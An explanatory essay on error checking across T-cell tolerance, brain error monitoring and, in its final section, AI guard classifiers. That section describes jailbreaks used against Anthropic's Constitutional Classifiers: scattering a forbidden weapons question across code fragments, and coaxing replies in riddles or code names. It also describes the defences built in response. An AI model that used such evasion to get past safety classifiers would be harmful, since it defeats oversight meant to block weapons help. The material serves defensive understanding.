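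Yu and colleagues suggest that the body keeps these cells because removing them would leave gaps for pathogens to exploit. To look for gaps, they took a hepatitis C peptide and made versions with each of the twenty amino acids at one position. Most donors had T cells for every version, including one that earlier researchers had thought was a blind spot. This fits the explanation, but they tested only one position in one viral peptide. The cells may also survive because the thymus cannot test them thoroughly in a few days.

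### What restrains the cells that escape?

Peripheral tolerance refers to the restraints that act on T cells after they leave the thymus. One is the two-signal rule, under which a T cell that has bound its peptide normally needs a second signal before it multiplies. This signal comes chiefly from B7, a protein on the cell displaying the peptide, when it binds to CD28 on the T cell. Specialised displaying cells make more B7 when they detect an infection or other trouble. A T cell that binds its peptide without the second signal tends to become anergic, or unresponsive.

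Under this rule, a self-reactive cell can pass through healthy tissue without doing harm. *Ocular antigen does not cause disease unless presented in the context of inflammation*, a study of an eye disease in mice, found that T cells attacked a protein in the eye only after encountering it during inflammation. A virus carrying the same protein could trigger the disease. The disease also required enough T cells specific for the protein, so it depended on the thymus as well.

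Inside the thymus, the same signal helps kill T cells. *B7-CD28 co-stimulation modulates central tolerance via thymic clonal deletion and Treg generation* found that mice without this signal failed to delete cells specific for several proteins that AIRE puts on display. Losing the signal therefore makes T cells harder to activate but lets more self-reactive ones leave the thymus.

Regulatory T cells provide another restraint. Their discovery began when researchers removed the thymus from mice three days after birth, expecting weak immunity, and the mice instead developed autoimmune diseases. In the early 1980s Shimon Sakaguchi protected such mice by injecting them with mature T cells from genetically identical animals, so some T cells were evidently restraining others. Few immunologists were interested, because an earlier theory of "suppressor" T cells had collapsed when some of its evidence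 proved false. In 1995 Sakaguchi identified the cells by a surface protein, CD25.

Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell reached the same cells by studying scurfy mice, a strain in which half the males are born with flaky skin and swollen lymph glands and die within weeks as T cells destroy their organs. They narrowed the cause to a stretch of the X chromosome with twenty possible genes, and found the mutation in the last one they examined. They named the gene Foxp3, and in 2001 showed that faults in the human version cause a rare disease called IPEX. Two years later, Sakaguchi and others showed that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

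Regulatory T cells work partly by using up a chemical that other T cells need. MIT's *Quorum sensing (Peripheral tolerance)*, a set of lecture notes, explains that activated T cells release interleukin-2, which they must also sense to multiply. Regulatory T cells consume it without making any. They are also more self-reactive on average than ordinary T cells, so the body's own peptides tend to attract regulatory T cells, which prevent an attack.

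This protection can break down. *CD4 T cell tolerance to tissue restricted self antigens* (2015) examined helper T cells specific for proteins found only in certain organs. For proteins in the lung and intestine, tolerance depended on regulatory T cells and broke down after repeated exposure to the protein. Tolerance produced by deleting the T cells persisted after the same exposure. Deletion lasts because no T cells remain to respond to the protein, whereas regulatory T cells have to keep outcompeting the ones that remain.

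Anergy and restraint by other cells also seem to depend on each other. In *The Impact of T Cell Intrinsic Antigen Adaptation on Peripheral Immune Tolerance*, self-reactive T cells that had adapted to a constantly present protein could still cause harmful antibodies and mild arthritis in mice. They caused much less harm when the mice had a normal population of other T cells.

### Can a group of T cells decide what one cannot?

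So many self-reactive cells escape that autoimmune disease should be nearly universal if any one of them could start an attack. Levine (2014), in a commentary on a model of the problem, gives the calculation. Let p be the chance that a T cell reacts to a given peptide, x the fraction of self-peptides it did not meet in the thymus, T the number of different T-cell receptors and N the number of self-peptides. Then

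chance that no T cell reacts to any self-peptide ≈ e^(−xpTN)

With reasonable estimates for the four quantities, the chance is about one in 10,000.

*Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself* (Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty, 2013) proposes that T cells attack only when enough of them respond to the same peptide. Interleukin-2 could signal how many are responding, since its concentration rises with the number of activated cells nearby. Mora and Walczak give the model's estimates: 10–30 T cells recognise a typical self-peptide, 50–100 recognise a typical foreign one, and the best threshold, or quorum, is about 40. In this model, the thymus can leave some self-reactive cells in place as long as the number that recognise each self-peptide stays below the quorum.

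A simple calculation shows how much a quorum can help. Suppose that an average of 60 T cells recognise a foreign peptide, and that threefold thinning, as in the men Yu and colleagues studied, leaves an average of 20 for a self-peptide. If the numbers vary only by chance, a quorum of 40 misses about one foreign peptide in 400 and raises a false alarm for about one self-peptide in 19,000. That is much better than letting single cells decide, but with 60,000 to 300,000 self-peptides on display, about 3 to 16 would still reach the quorum.

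The result also depends heavily on what fraction of self-specific T cells the thymus removes. If every T cell met a random 2–10% of self-peptides, the thymus would remove at most a tenth of the cells specific for any one of them, and the quorum would barely separate self from foreign. The model therefore works only if T cells meet many self-peptides far more often than that average suggests. The SMCY result shows that the thymus can remove enough of the cells specific for one peptide.

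Mora and Walczak raise a more serious objection. The number of T cells that recognise a peptide before selection varies tenfold or a hundredfold from one peptide to another, so a count taken after selection cannot show whether the thymus removed any. If 200 cells recognise a self-peptide and the thymus removes half, 100 remain, as many as for a foreign peptide that began with 100 and lost none.

Experiments show that T cells make some decisions collectively. *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (2019) describes live imaging in which, when more than about 30 T cells were together, they were more likely to start turning into memory cells, which respond faster to a later infection. The rate of this change depended on the number of cells present at that moment. This is close to the predicted quorum, but the experiment tested how T cells develop after activation, not whether they avoid attacking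 the body.

*Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* could not accurately predict a T cell's stage or type from a single receptor sequence. Telling the groups apart required pooling at least a few dozen receptors. This is indirect evidence that thymic selection may only make T cells with certain receptors more or less likely to survive. However, the researchers sequenced the two halves of each receptor separately, so they could have missed information in how the halves pair up.

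A quorum can also fail if too many self-reactive T cells leave the thymus. *An integrated view of immunological tolerance* (Bretscher, 2022) argues that a T cell is inactivated if it meets its peptide alone but activated if it does so in a group. Self-reactive cells normally escape the thymus one or a few at a time, and constant contact with the body's proteins disables them. If central tolerance failed, they would arrive fast enough to form groups, and the mechanism that normally disables them would activate them. Mismatch repair in *E. coli* similarly fails when proofreading stops and too many errors reach it. In Bretscher's account the failure is worse, because the later check starts the attack instead of only letting errors through.

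Regulatory T cells may distinguish self from foreign without a fixed quorum. *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations* presents a mathematical model in which they do so even when ordinary T cells bind to self and foreign peptides with overlapping strengths. Regulatory T cells and a quorum could easily work together, since both mechanisms depend on interleukin-2.

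### Is the reference the body itself, or healthy tissue?

In the traditional account, the immune system distinguishes self from non-self, using the peptides in the thymus as its reference. In 1994 the American immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed an alternative, the danger model, in which injured or abnormally dying cells release alarm signals that make nearby displaying cells provide the second signal. In this model, the immune system responds to damage and can ignore harmless foreign material.

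This would help explain why people usually tolerate food and their gut bacteria, and why a mother's immune system doesn't reject her foetus. It also fits the way vaccines work, since a purified foreign protein often provokes little response without an adjuvant, an added ingredient that irritates the tissue or imitates an infection. Kourilsky, Margulies and colleagues (2016), in *The natural defense system and the normative self model*, note that necrosis, a disorderly form of cell death, sends strong signals to the immune system, while orderly cell death does not. Necrosis occurs in cancer and other conditions as well as in infections, so the immune system can respond to it when nothing foreign is present.

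The evidence from adjuvants has another explanation, though. Charles Janeway, another American immunologist, argued in 1989 that displaying cells recognise molecules typical of microbes, such as a component of bacterial cell walls. Researchers have since found receptors for many such molecules, and some adjuvants contain them. Displaying cells can respond to both damage and microbes, so it is hard to attribute an adjuvant's effect to either signal alone.

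Transplants are a harder problem for the danger model. A kidney from an identical twin suffers much the same surgical injury as one from a stranger, yet the immune system accepts the twin's kidney and, without drugs, rejects the stranger's, so damage cannot explain the difference. A supporter of the model can reply that the thymus has already removed or disabled the T cells that would attack the twin's kidney, but then the model needs the list of the body's own peptides as a second reference. The woman in Yu and colleagues' study is another difficult case. If her T cells multiplied during a healthy pregnancy, they responded to a foreign protein without obvious danger. However, childbirth itself injures tissue, and one woman is very little evidence.

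*Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (2025) points out two problems with the self/non-self account. It may be circular, if "non-self" just means whatever triggers an immune response, and two categories are too few. A mutated protein in a tumour comes from the body but should be attacked, while food is foreign but should not be. Kourilsky and colleagues suggest comparing everything with the body's normal condition, so that a misfolded protein and a bacterium both count as abnormal. This covers more cases, but "normal" is so broad that it is hard to say what observation would contradict the theory.

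Another proposal holds that the immune system responds to change and adapts to anything constant. Mora and Walczak find this hard to reconcile with cytomegalovirus, an infection that usually causes no symptoms but stays in the body for life and occupies a large and growing share of its T cells.

The two-signal rule is compatible with both of the main accounts. A T cell's receptor responds to a particular peptide, while the second signal depends on conditions around the cell. The thymus screens receptors against the body's own proteins, but whether a T cell attacks also depends on signs of infection or damage. This creates a predictable weakness, because a real infection supplies the second signal to every T cell in the area, including self-reactive ones.

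Some pathogens also carry proteins that resemble the body's own. *What Determines the Class of Immunity an Antigen Induces?* describes experiments from the 1960s in which rabbits injected with a turkey thyroid protein made antibodies that also bound to the rabbits' own version of the protein. In people, infection with group A streptococcus can lead to rheumatic heart disease, in which antibodies bind to both the bacterium and heart tissue.

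### What do the false alarms cost?

Rare inherited diseases show what happens when one layer of protection fails. People without a working AIRE gene develop an illness, usually starting in childhood, in which the immune system attacks several organs, most often the parathyroid and adrenal glands. Their thymus doesn't display many of the body's proteins, so it misses all the T cells that target those proteins. Requiring a quorum of T cells for an attack then offers little protection, because it relies on the thymus having already thinned out those cells.

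IPEX, the human disease caused by faults in FOXP3, mostly affects boys, who have only one X chromosome. It typically causes severe diarrhoea, eczema and diabetes in infancy, and is often fatal without treatment. Central tolerance and the two-signal rule are largely intact in these children, but neither can make up for the missing regulatory T cells.

The causes of common autoimmune diseases are less clear. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. *Understanding Autoimmunity* explains that variants of the insulin gene can alter how much insulin the thymus displays, which may let more of the dangerous T cells escape. Yu and colleagues found 2.7 times as many T cells that recognize a precursor of insulin in five people with type 1 diabetes as in five without. The healthy people also had these cells, so escape from the thymus is not enough to cause the disease.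 The higher count might also result from the disease, since T cells multiply when they attack.

Together, these diseases are common. *Incidence, prevalence, and co-occurrence of autoimmune disorders over time* (Conrad, Misra and colleagues, 2023) analysed the records of 22 million people in the UK and found that about 10% had at least one of 19 autoimmune diseases. The rate was 13% among women and 7% among men. Other national figures are similar. *Tissue-specific clustering of genetic correlations across autoimmune diseases* reports 11.2% among 6.3 million people, and *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* reports 8.6% in Germany in 2022. The studies counted different sets of diseases, so the differences between their figures mean little.

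Autoimmune disease can affect one person in ten even if a single immune check rarely raises a false alarm. T cells inspect the body's cells continuously for decades, so a tiny chance of error per inspection can add up to a substantial lifetime risk.

Some cancer drugs, called checkpoint inhibitors, raise that risk because they are designed to block two of the body's restraints on T cells. Tumours can exploit these restraints to escape attack. (These checkpoints are unrelated to the ones that halt cell division.) One restraint is CTLA-4, a protein on T cells that competes with CD28 for B7 and so reduces the second signal. The other is PD-1, a T-cell protein that weakens T cells that are already active, often within the tissue they are attacking.

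A trial called CheckMate 067 compared the drugs in 945 people with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Its first results, published in 2015, were:

| Treatment | Patients whose tumours shrank substantially | Patients with severe side effects from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab (blocks CTLA-4) | 19% | 27% |
| Nivolumab (blocks PD-1) | 44% | 16% |
| Both drugs | 58% | 55% |

Inflammation of the bowel and liver was common, though not every side effect in the table was an immune attack. Blocking both restraints shrank more tumours than nivolumab alone, but it more than tripled the rate of severe side effects. Nivolumab alone shrank more tumours than ipilimumab alone and caused fewer severe side effects. A stronger attack on the tumour therefore does not always mean more harm to the patient, and the harm also depends on which restraint the drug removes.

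The rarer side effects can be the most dangerous. *A model-informed approach to assess the risk* concerns one of them, autoimmune myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle caused by these drugs. It affects around 1% of patients or fewer but kills a large share of those who develop it. In a 2018 analysis of many trials, side effects of all kinds killed about 0.4% of patients taking a PD-1 inhibitor and 1.2% of those taking a combination.

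## How does the brain detect its own mistakes, and when does it miss them?

A person typing or driving makes several movements a second, so the brain has to do much of its checking during a movement or just after it, whereas the thymus tests a T cell for days before the cell can do harm. Many of the errors the brain catches are slips, in which someone knows the right action but performs a different one.

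Psychologists produce slips in the laboratory with the flanker task. A volunteer sees three letters, such as SHS, and presses one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S. When the outer letters differ from the middle one, they can prompt the wrong key. According to *Metacognition in human decision-making*, error rates on these mismatched rows can exceed 20% under modest time pressure. Volunteers often know they have pressed the wrong key before anyone tells them.

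### A signal within a tenth of a second

Research groups led by Michael Falkenstein (1991) and William Gehring (1993) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people doing fast tasks like this one. They found a brief negative voltage over the front and middle of the head when people made errors. This signal, the error-related negativity or ERN, peaks about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the wrong response. A slower positive wave, the Pe, peaks another 200 to 400 milliseconds later.

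Scalp electrodes record the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons. Electrodes inside the brain, which some people with epilepsy have so that surgeons can find where their seizures begin, can also record single neurons. Fu, Sajad and colleagues review single-neuron recordings in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*. Some neurons in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, fire more after errors than after correct responses, and others fire less. In both monkeys and people, the change is largest about 100 milliseconds after the wrong action. It is timed to the muscle movement and comes before any outside feedback, so the neurons are not simply responding to seeing a bad result.

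The error signal appears first in an area involved in preparing movements, and about 30 milliseconds later in the middle cingulate cortex, just below it. When researchers recorded from both places at once, the signal appeared in the cingulate cortex only if it had already appeared in the movement area. People often respond more slowly on the trial after an error, which can make them more accurate, but the error signal does not always lead to this adjustment.

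### Comparison or conflict?

One explanation of the ERN is that the brain compares the response it has made with the response it should have made. When a hurried volunteer presses the wrong key in the flanker task, the brain probably hasn't finished processing the letters. It continues processing them after the keypress, works out the correct response, and can then detect the error.

Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the brain instead detects conflict, meaning that it has partly activated two incompatible responses at once. In their theory of conflict monitoring, the amount of conflict between two responses is

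conflict = a₁ × a₂ × w

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two responses and w is how strongly each inhibits the other. Suppose that w is 1. Just after a correct press, the right response might have an activation of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, so the conflict is 0.09. Just after a slip, the wrong response might still be at 0.8 when further processing raises the right one to 0.6, and the conflict is 0.48. As *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out, no part of the brain then has to know that an error is occurring. A conflict detector needs no reference, because it only measures whether the generator is pulling in two directions.

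The comparison and conflict theories can make opposite predictions about errors that closely resemble the correct movement. The comparison theory predicts a smaller ERN because the mismatch is smaller. One interpretation of the conflict theory, described in *Flanker task parameters are related to the strength of association*, predicts a larger ERN because similar movements should conflict more. *The extended fronto-striatal model of obsessive compulsive disorder* cites several experiments in which the ERN was larger when the wrong and right responses were more different, which favours the comparison theory. It also gives a common objection to that theory, that the brain region thought to produce the ERN is often active on correct trials, when a comparison should find no mismatch.

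Scalp recordings also show a small ERN-like wave on some correct trials. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* reports that this wave is prominent when the letters conflict, as the conflict theory would suggest. But its timing is a problem for the theory. In simulations, conflict peaks after the response on errors and before the response on correct trials, yet the small wave comes after correct responses.

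The conflict theory also predicts a larger ERN after errors on easy trials, because the correct response becomes strongly active after the person makes the wrong one. Consistent with this, *Monitoring of language selection errors in switching* found a larger ERN when people switched from their first language to their second, the direction in which they were more accurate. But comparing the actual response with the correct one could produce the same result, since a more strongly active correct response is also a clearer reference.

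Recordings from single neurons count against the simplest version of the conflict theory, in which one detector handles both conflict and errors. Fu and colleagues report that the human neurons that signal conflict before a response are different from the ones that signal errors. But the theory attributes the ERN to conflict after the response, and other neurons signal conflict at that stage. Fu, Beam and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex*, found neurons for conflict and for errors mixed together in the same region, so a method that averages over the region would have trouble telling them apart. The brain may well use both comparison and conflict to detect errors.

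### Predicting the result of a movement

To catch a slip within a tenth of a second, the brain needs a fast record of what it has just told the muscles to do. That record is corollary discharge, a copy of the motor command sent to other parts of the brain while the command itself goes to the muscles. The brain uses the copy to predict how the movement will look and feel.

Each time the eyes jump, the image on the retina shifts, but the world seems to stay still because the brain has predicted the shift. If someone gently pushes the side of one eye with a finger, the image also shifts, but the world appears to move. The brain sent no matching command to the eye muscles, so it didn't predict the shift.

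The same mechanism helps explain why people cannot easily tickle themselves. In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had volunteers move a robotic device that stroked their palms. The touch felt less ticklish than when the experimenters controlled the device. It became more ticklish as the researchers increased the delay between the volunteer's movement and the touch, up to 300 milliseconds, presumably because the touch no longer matched the brain's prediction.

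Corollary discharge lets the brain check a movement in two ways. The brain can compare the predicted sensation with the actual one, which reveals a movement that did not go as commanded, such as a foot missing a step. It can also compare the copied command with the intended action, which can reveal a wrong command before any sensation arrives. This second check could explain why the ERN appears so quickly. In 2004, Allain and colleagues recorded an ERN in a patient who had lost the senses of touch and limb position, which suggests that the signal does not depend on feeling the movement.

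Neither check can find a mistake in the intention itself. If a driver turns left because they wrongly believe the office is on the left, their action matches their intention.

### Two checks in typing

A typist can check a word by how the keystrokes felt or by how it looks on the screen. The two normally agree, so it is hard to tell which one the typist is using. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) separated the two cues by secretly altering what appeared on the screen.

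Logan and Crump had skilled typists copy single words while their typing appeared on a screen as usual. The computer inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly and corrected some they had typed wrongly. The researchers measured how fast the typists continued after each error and asked them whether they had typed the words correctly.

| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | Did typing slow down? | What typists tended to report |
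|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No | Correct |
| Error | Error | Yes | Error |
| Correct word | Inserted error | No | Error |
| Error | Corrected word | Yes | Correct |

The typists' fingers slowed only after errors they had really made, whatever the screen showed. But their reports mostly matched what was on the screen. They accepted blame for errors the computer had inserted and credit for words it had corrected.

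Logan and Crump ran three versions of the experiment with increasingly direct questions. In the first, they asked about errors only after the typing was over. In the second, typists judged each word as soon as they had typed it. In the third, the typists knew that the computer might insert or correct errors and had to say whether it had done so. The illusion weakened, but typists still often claimed corrected words as their own accurate work.

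People tend to slow down after any rare, surprising event, so slowing alone does not prove that the brain has detected an error. But the inserted errors were also rare, and the typists did not slow down after them.

Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two checkers. An inner loop compares the keystrokes with the ones the word requires, so it caught errors that the computer had hidden. An outer loop compares the screen with the word the typist meant to write, so it caught errors that the computer had added. It is usually sensible for typists to judge from the screen who made an error, because outside an experiment the words on it are nearly always the ones they typed, but this fails when something else can change the screen.

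Both loops depend on the typist's knowledge of spelling. If the typist believes that "seperate" is correct, the keystrokes match the plan and the screen matches the intended word, so neither loop detects the error.

### Errors that people do not notice

Recordings of brain activity also suggest that the fast check and conscious awareness are partly separate. In one task, volunteers have to look away from a flash of light, but their eyes often dart towards it first without their noticing. Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues reported in 2001 that the ERN was about as large after these unnoticed errors as after noticed ones, but the later Pe wave was much larger when people noticed the error.

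*Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists several other studies that found no link between the size of the ERN and awareness, but calls the evidence mixed. *Errare machinale est* cites studies in which awareness did affect the ERN. Unnoticed errors may also differ from noticed ones in other ways, such as being smaller or quicker to correct, which makes the two hard to compare.

In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) studied seven patients with damage around the front of the anterior cingulate cortex. The patients' brain activity at the moment of response no longer distinguished errors from correct responses normally, but they could still report their errors aloud. The group was small, but the results suggest that people can be aware of an error even when this fast signal is impaired.

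Awareness may instead depend on evidence that builds up from several sources after the response, which is how *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* interprets the Pe. The paper cites earlier work in which the sizes of the ERN and the Pe were only weakly correlated from trial to trial. When volunteers in its own experiment had to work faster or slower, the Pe changed clearly but the ERN did not.

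### Why a checker needs evidence of its own

People can also doubt a decision that they carried out as intended. *Metacognition* is a mind's judgement of its own thoughts and decisions, such as its confidence in an answer. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model it mathematically, covering both confidence and error detection. They treat judging one's own decision as the same kind of problem as judging someone else's.

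Suppose dots on a screen drift either left or right. An actor receives noisy evidence, A, which averages +1 when the dots drift right and −1 when they drift left. The actor chooses right if A is above zero and left otherwise. A rater receives the actor's choice and its own noisy evidence, R, which has the same averages as A. The rater then calculates the probability that the choice was correct. The model has three adjustable quantities: the noise in A, the noise in R, and the correlation between them, ρ.

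If the rater has only the actor's evidence, then R = A. With a noise level (standard deviation) of 1 and both directions equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the dots are drifting right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2A))

This is above 50% whenever A is positive, which is also when the actor chooses right. The same reasoning applies to choosing left. If the dots are drifting left but noise makes A equal to +0.05, the actor wrongly chooses right and the rater is 52% confident in that choice. If noise makes A equal to +1, the actor is just as wrong and the rater is 88% confident. The rater can have low confidence, but it can never conclude that the choice was probably wrong, since evidence strong enough to support that conclusion would have led the actor to choose differently. (A language model that rereads its own answer may face a similar difficulty.)

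A rater with separate evidence can disagree with the actor. Suppose that A and R are equally noisy and uncorrelated. The actor is right 84% of the time, which is itself a reason to trust the choice. If the actor chooses right, the odds that the choice is correct are

odds = e^(2R) × 0.84 / 0.16

The last part of the formula is about 5.3, so R must be below about −0.83, which is fairly strong evidence against the choice, before the rater judges an error more likely than not. R is that low on 57% of the actor's errors.

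The table shows the same calculation for other kinds of evidence. An error counts as detected if the rater thinks the choice was more likely wrong than right.

| Evidence available to the rater | Errors detected | False alarms on correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only the actor's evidence | 0% | 0% |
| Separate evidence, correlation 0.9 | 13% | 1.8% |
| Separate evidence, correlation 0.5 | 34% | 3.2% |
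| Separate evidence, no correlation | 57% | 3.3% |
| The actor's evidence plus an equally good new sample | 67% | 3.2% |
| Separate evidence, no correlation, half the noise | 94% | 0.8% |

The separate evidence is equally accurate in the second, third and fourth rows. Detection falls from 57% to 13% only because the rater's evidence becomes more likely to mislead on the same trials as the actor's.

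Sharing evidence does not in itself make a rater worse at detecting errors. A rater with both the actor's evidence and a new sample detects more errors than one with only a separate sample of the same quality, because it has more information in total. This resembles the flanker task, where the brain keeps processing the letters after the volunteer has pressed a key.

The model also predicts that people should judge their decisions better after acting than before, because the action gives the rater information about evidence it has no direct access to. Fleming and Daw compared this prediction with an experiment by other researchers, in which people decided whether a word solved an anagram. Confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when people gave them after deciding. Confidence was also lower after deciding, as the model predicted, but the difference was not statistically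 significant.

A rater can also do much worse than the actor. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have blindsight, which means they can identify objects well above chance but have little idea which of their answers are right. In the model, the actor has usable evidence but the rater's evidence is very noisy. People also sometimes detect their errors better than their success at the task would suggest.

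Fleming and Daw's model is flexible enough to fit many results, which makes it hard to disprove. In a competing signal-detection model, confidence uses a noisier copy of the evidence behind the choice. This model has fitted some confidence ratings better than models with two parallel streams of evidence, but Fleming and Daw can treat it as a special case of theirs. They do not claim that every judgement of confidence requires the full calculation.

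### Defending a choice that someone else made

In the typing experiment, people accepted a false record of what they had typed. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people would also accept a false record of what they had preferred.

In one experiment, 120 participants looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and less similar faces, they detected no more than 27%. Including swaps that participants mentioned only in an interview afterwards, the overall detection rate was at most 26%.

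Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Participants explained the swapped choices with about as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some gave a reason that applied only to the face they had rejected, such as its dark hair when the face they had chosen was blonde. Others mentioned a feature of their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it without noticing the swap.

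However, people may notice a swap and not mention it, so a failure to report one is poor evidence that they missed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with two computer versions of the task and 64 participants. Participants reported between 56% and 60% of the swaps at the time, far more than in the card-trick experiment. Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and asked participants to pick out the altered pairs. Across both versions, participants identified about 65% of the swaps they had not reported.

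That average combines very different results. Participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps of colour photographs, but only 29% of the unreported swaps of faces. In the face version, they also wrongly picked out about 9% of the unaltered pairs, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Some participants may also have realised that a picture had been wrong only during the memory test. Choice blindness for unfamiliar faces therefore looks less common than the original result suggested, but the new experiments do not rule it out.

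The participants' pupils also widened after swaps, including ones they did not report. The researchers interpreted this as surprise and as further evidence that people had noticed. But in the face version, pupils widened even after swaps that participants neither reported nor later identified. Like the ERN, a change in pupil size might reflect a mismatch that never reaches awareness.

Most of those who had reported only some swaps said they stayed silent because they first assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Like Logan and Crump's typists, they blamed themselves for something the computer had done. Nine of the ten who reported no swaps during the task thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

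### Denying paralysis

Some people whose left side is paralysed after a stroke insist that they can move it. When asked to raise their left arm, they may say they have raised it even though it hasn't moved. Neurologists call this anosognosia for hemiplegia. It is most common after damage to the right side of the brain and often fades within days or weeks.

Many of these patients have lost feeling in the arm or pay little attention to the left side of space, so they receive less evidence that the arm has not moved. But other patients with the same problems know that they are paralysed. Another explanation, based on corollary discharge, is that the brain may still plan the movement and predict its result, but fail to register that the prediction was wrong. The patient would then experience the predicted movement as if it had happened.

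Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a small group of paralysed patients, some of whom denied their paralysis. The patients watched a realistic rubber hand placed as though it were their own left hand. Those who denied their paralysis were more likely to say the motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it than when they expected someone else to move it. Their intention to move seems to have outweighed what they saw.

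In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues described a patient who stopped denying her paralysis as soon as she watched a video of herself. The video let her see herself as another person would, while she was not trying to move. This fits the idea that a checker needs evidence separate from the generator's, but it is a single case in a condition that often ends without treatment.

### Does a delusion need two failures?

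Patients who deny their paralysis usually hear from doctors and relatives that they cannot move. A faulty comparison between prediction and result might explain why the arm feels as if it has moved, but not why the patient rejects all other evidence of the paralysis. Max Coltheart, Martin Davies, Robyn Langdon and colleagues developed a two-factor theory of delusions to explain such cases. The first factor is an abnormal experience that suggests a false belief. The second is damage to the process that would normally evaluate and reject the belief.

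Their best-known example is the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a close relative. Most people sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face. Hadyn Ellis and colleagues found in 1997 that five people with the delusion lacked this response, although they could recognise faces. A man whose wife looks right but feels like a stranger could come to think that she is an impostor.

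However, an abnormal experience doesn't seem to be enough to cause a delusion. Some people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes also lack the normal response to familiar faces, yet do not believe in impostors. According to the theory, their belief evaluation still works. The same argument applies to paralysis, since some patients who have lost both movement and feeling accept that they are paralysed.

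One objection is that the two groups may not have the same experience. Damage to the frontal lobes can weaken bodily responses to many things that evoke emotion, so a relative's face would not stand out as strange. Someone with the Capgras delusion may lose the response mainly to familiar faces, which could be much more disturbing. If so, a difference in the first factor alone might explain who becomes deluded. The American psychologist Brendan Maher argued for a theory of this kind, in which delusions are fairly normal attempts to explain very abnormal experiences.

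The second factor is also vague. Someone with the Capgras delusion may reason well about money, politics and even other people's delusions, yet a general failure to evaluate beliefs should produce many false beliefs, not just one. Supporters can reply that the person has only one abnormal experience powerful enough to suggest such a belief, or that their ability to evaluate beliefs is weakened rather than absent. But unless researchers can measure the second factor independently, they risk inferring it from the delusion it is supposed to explain.

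Brain damage provides some independent evidence. In 2017, Ryan Darby and colleagues studied where the lesions were in 17 people with Capgras and similar delusions. The lesions were in different places, but nearly all were in areas connected both to a region involved in familiarity and to part of the right frontal cortex. Supporters of the two-factor theory can match these regions to the two factors.

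However, the frontal region also responds when events violate expectations, which fits a rival theory. Philip Corlett, Paul Fletcher, Chris Frith and others have proposed that many delusions come from faulty prediction errors, the brain's signals that something differs from what it expected. If such a signal is too strong or comes at the wrong time, an ordinary event can seem to need an explanation. Further faulty signals could then reinforce a false explanation, even without a separate failure in how the brain evaluates beliefs.

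## How are AI systems paired with separate checkers, and how well do the checkers work?

Researchers have to use scalp recordings and brain injuries to infer how the brain checks itself. The designers of an AI system, by contrast, choose what information its checker gets and what happens when the checker finds an error, and some publish how often it fails.

Engineers had a general design for pairing a complex system with a separate checker long before language models. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller runs a machine most of the time because it performs best, although nobody can fully verify it. A simpler controller, which engineers have verified, serves as a backup. A checker monitors the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state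 from which that controller could not recover it. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a backup that used the control laws of the older 747.

Simplex works because engineers can calculate the recoverable range from the equations of motion, and because the simple controller can do the whole job, though less well. Most AI systems have neither advantage. No equation separates safe answers to a chemistry question from dangerous ones, and no simple program can take over from a model that is halfway through writing software. Developers therefore mostly use another trained model as the checker, and it also makes mistakes.

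### Screening text

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard classifiers, models that screen another model's inputs and outputs for forbidden content. They mainly target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their reference for what is forbidden is a "constitution", a written list of what the guarded model may and may not help with. Anthropic uses the list to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and trains the classifiers on them.

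The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations and required 23% more computation.

Attackers found ways around it, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts into two groups. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and asked the model to put it together. Others got the model to answer in riddles or code names, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

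Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation to run, so the researchers put a linear probe in front of it. The probe needs much less computation because it applies a simple formula to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and the system uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to stop the reply. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check.

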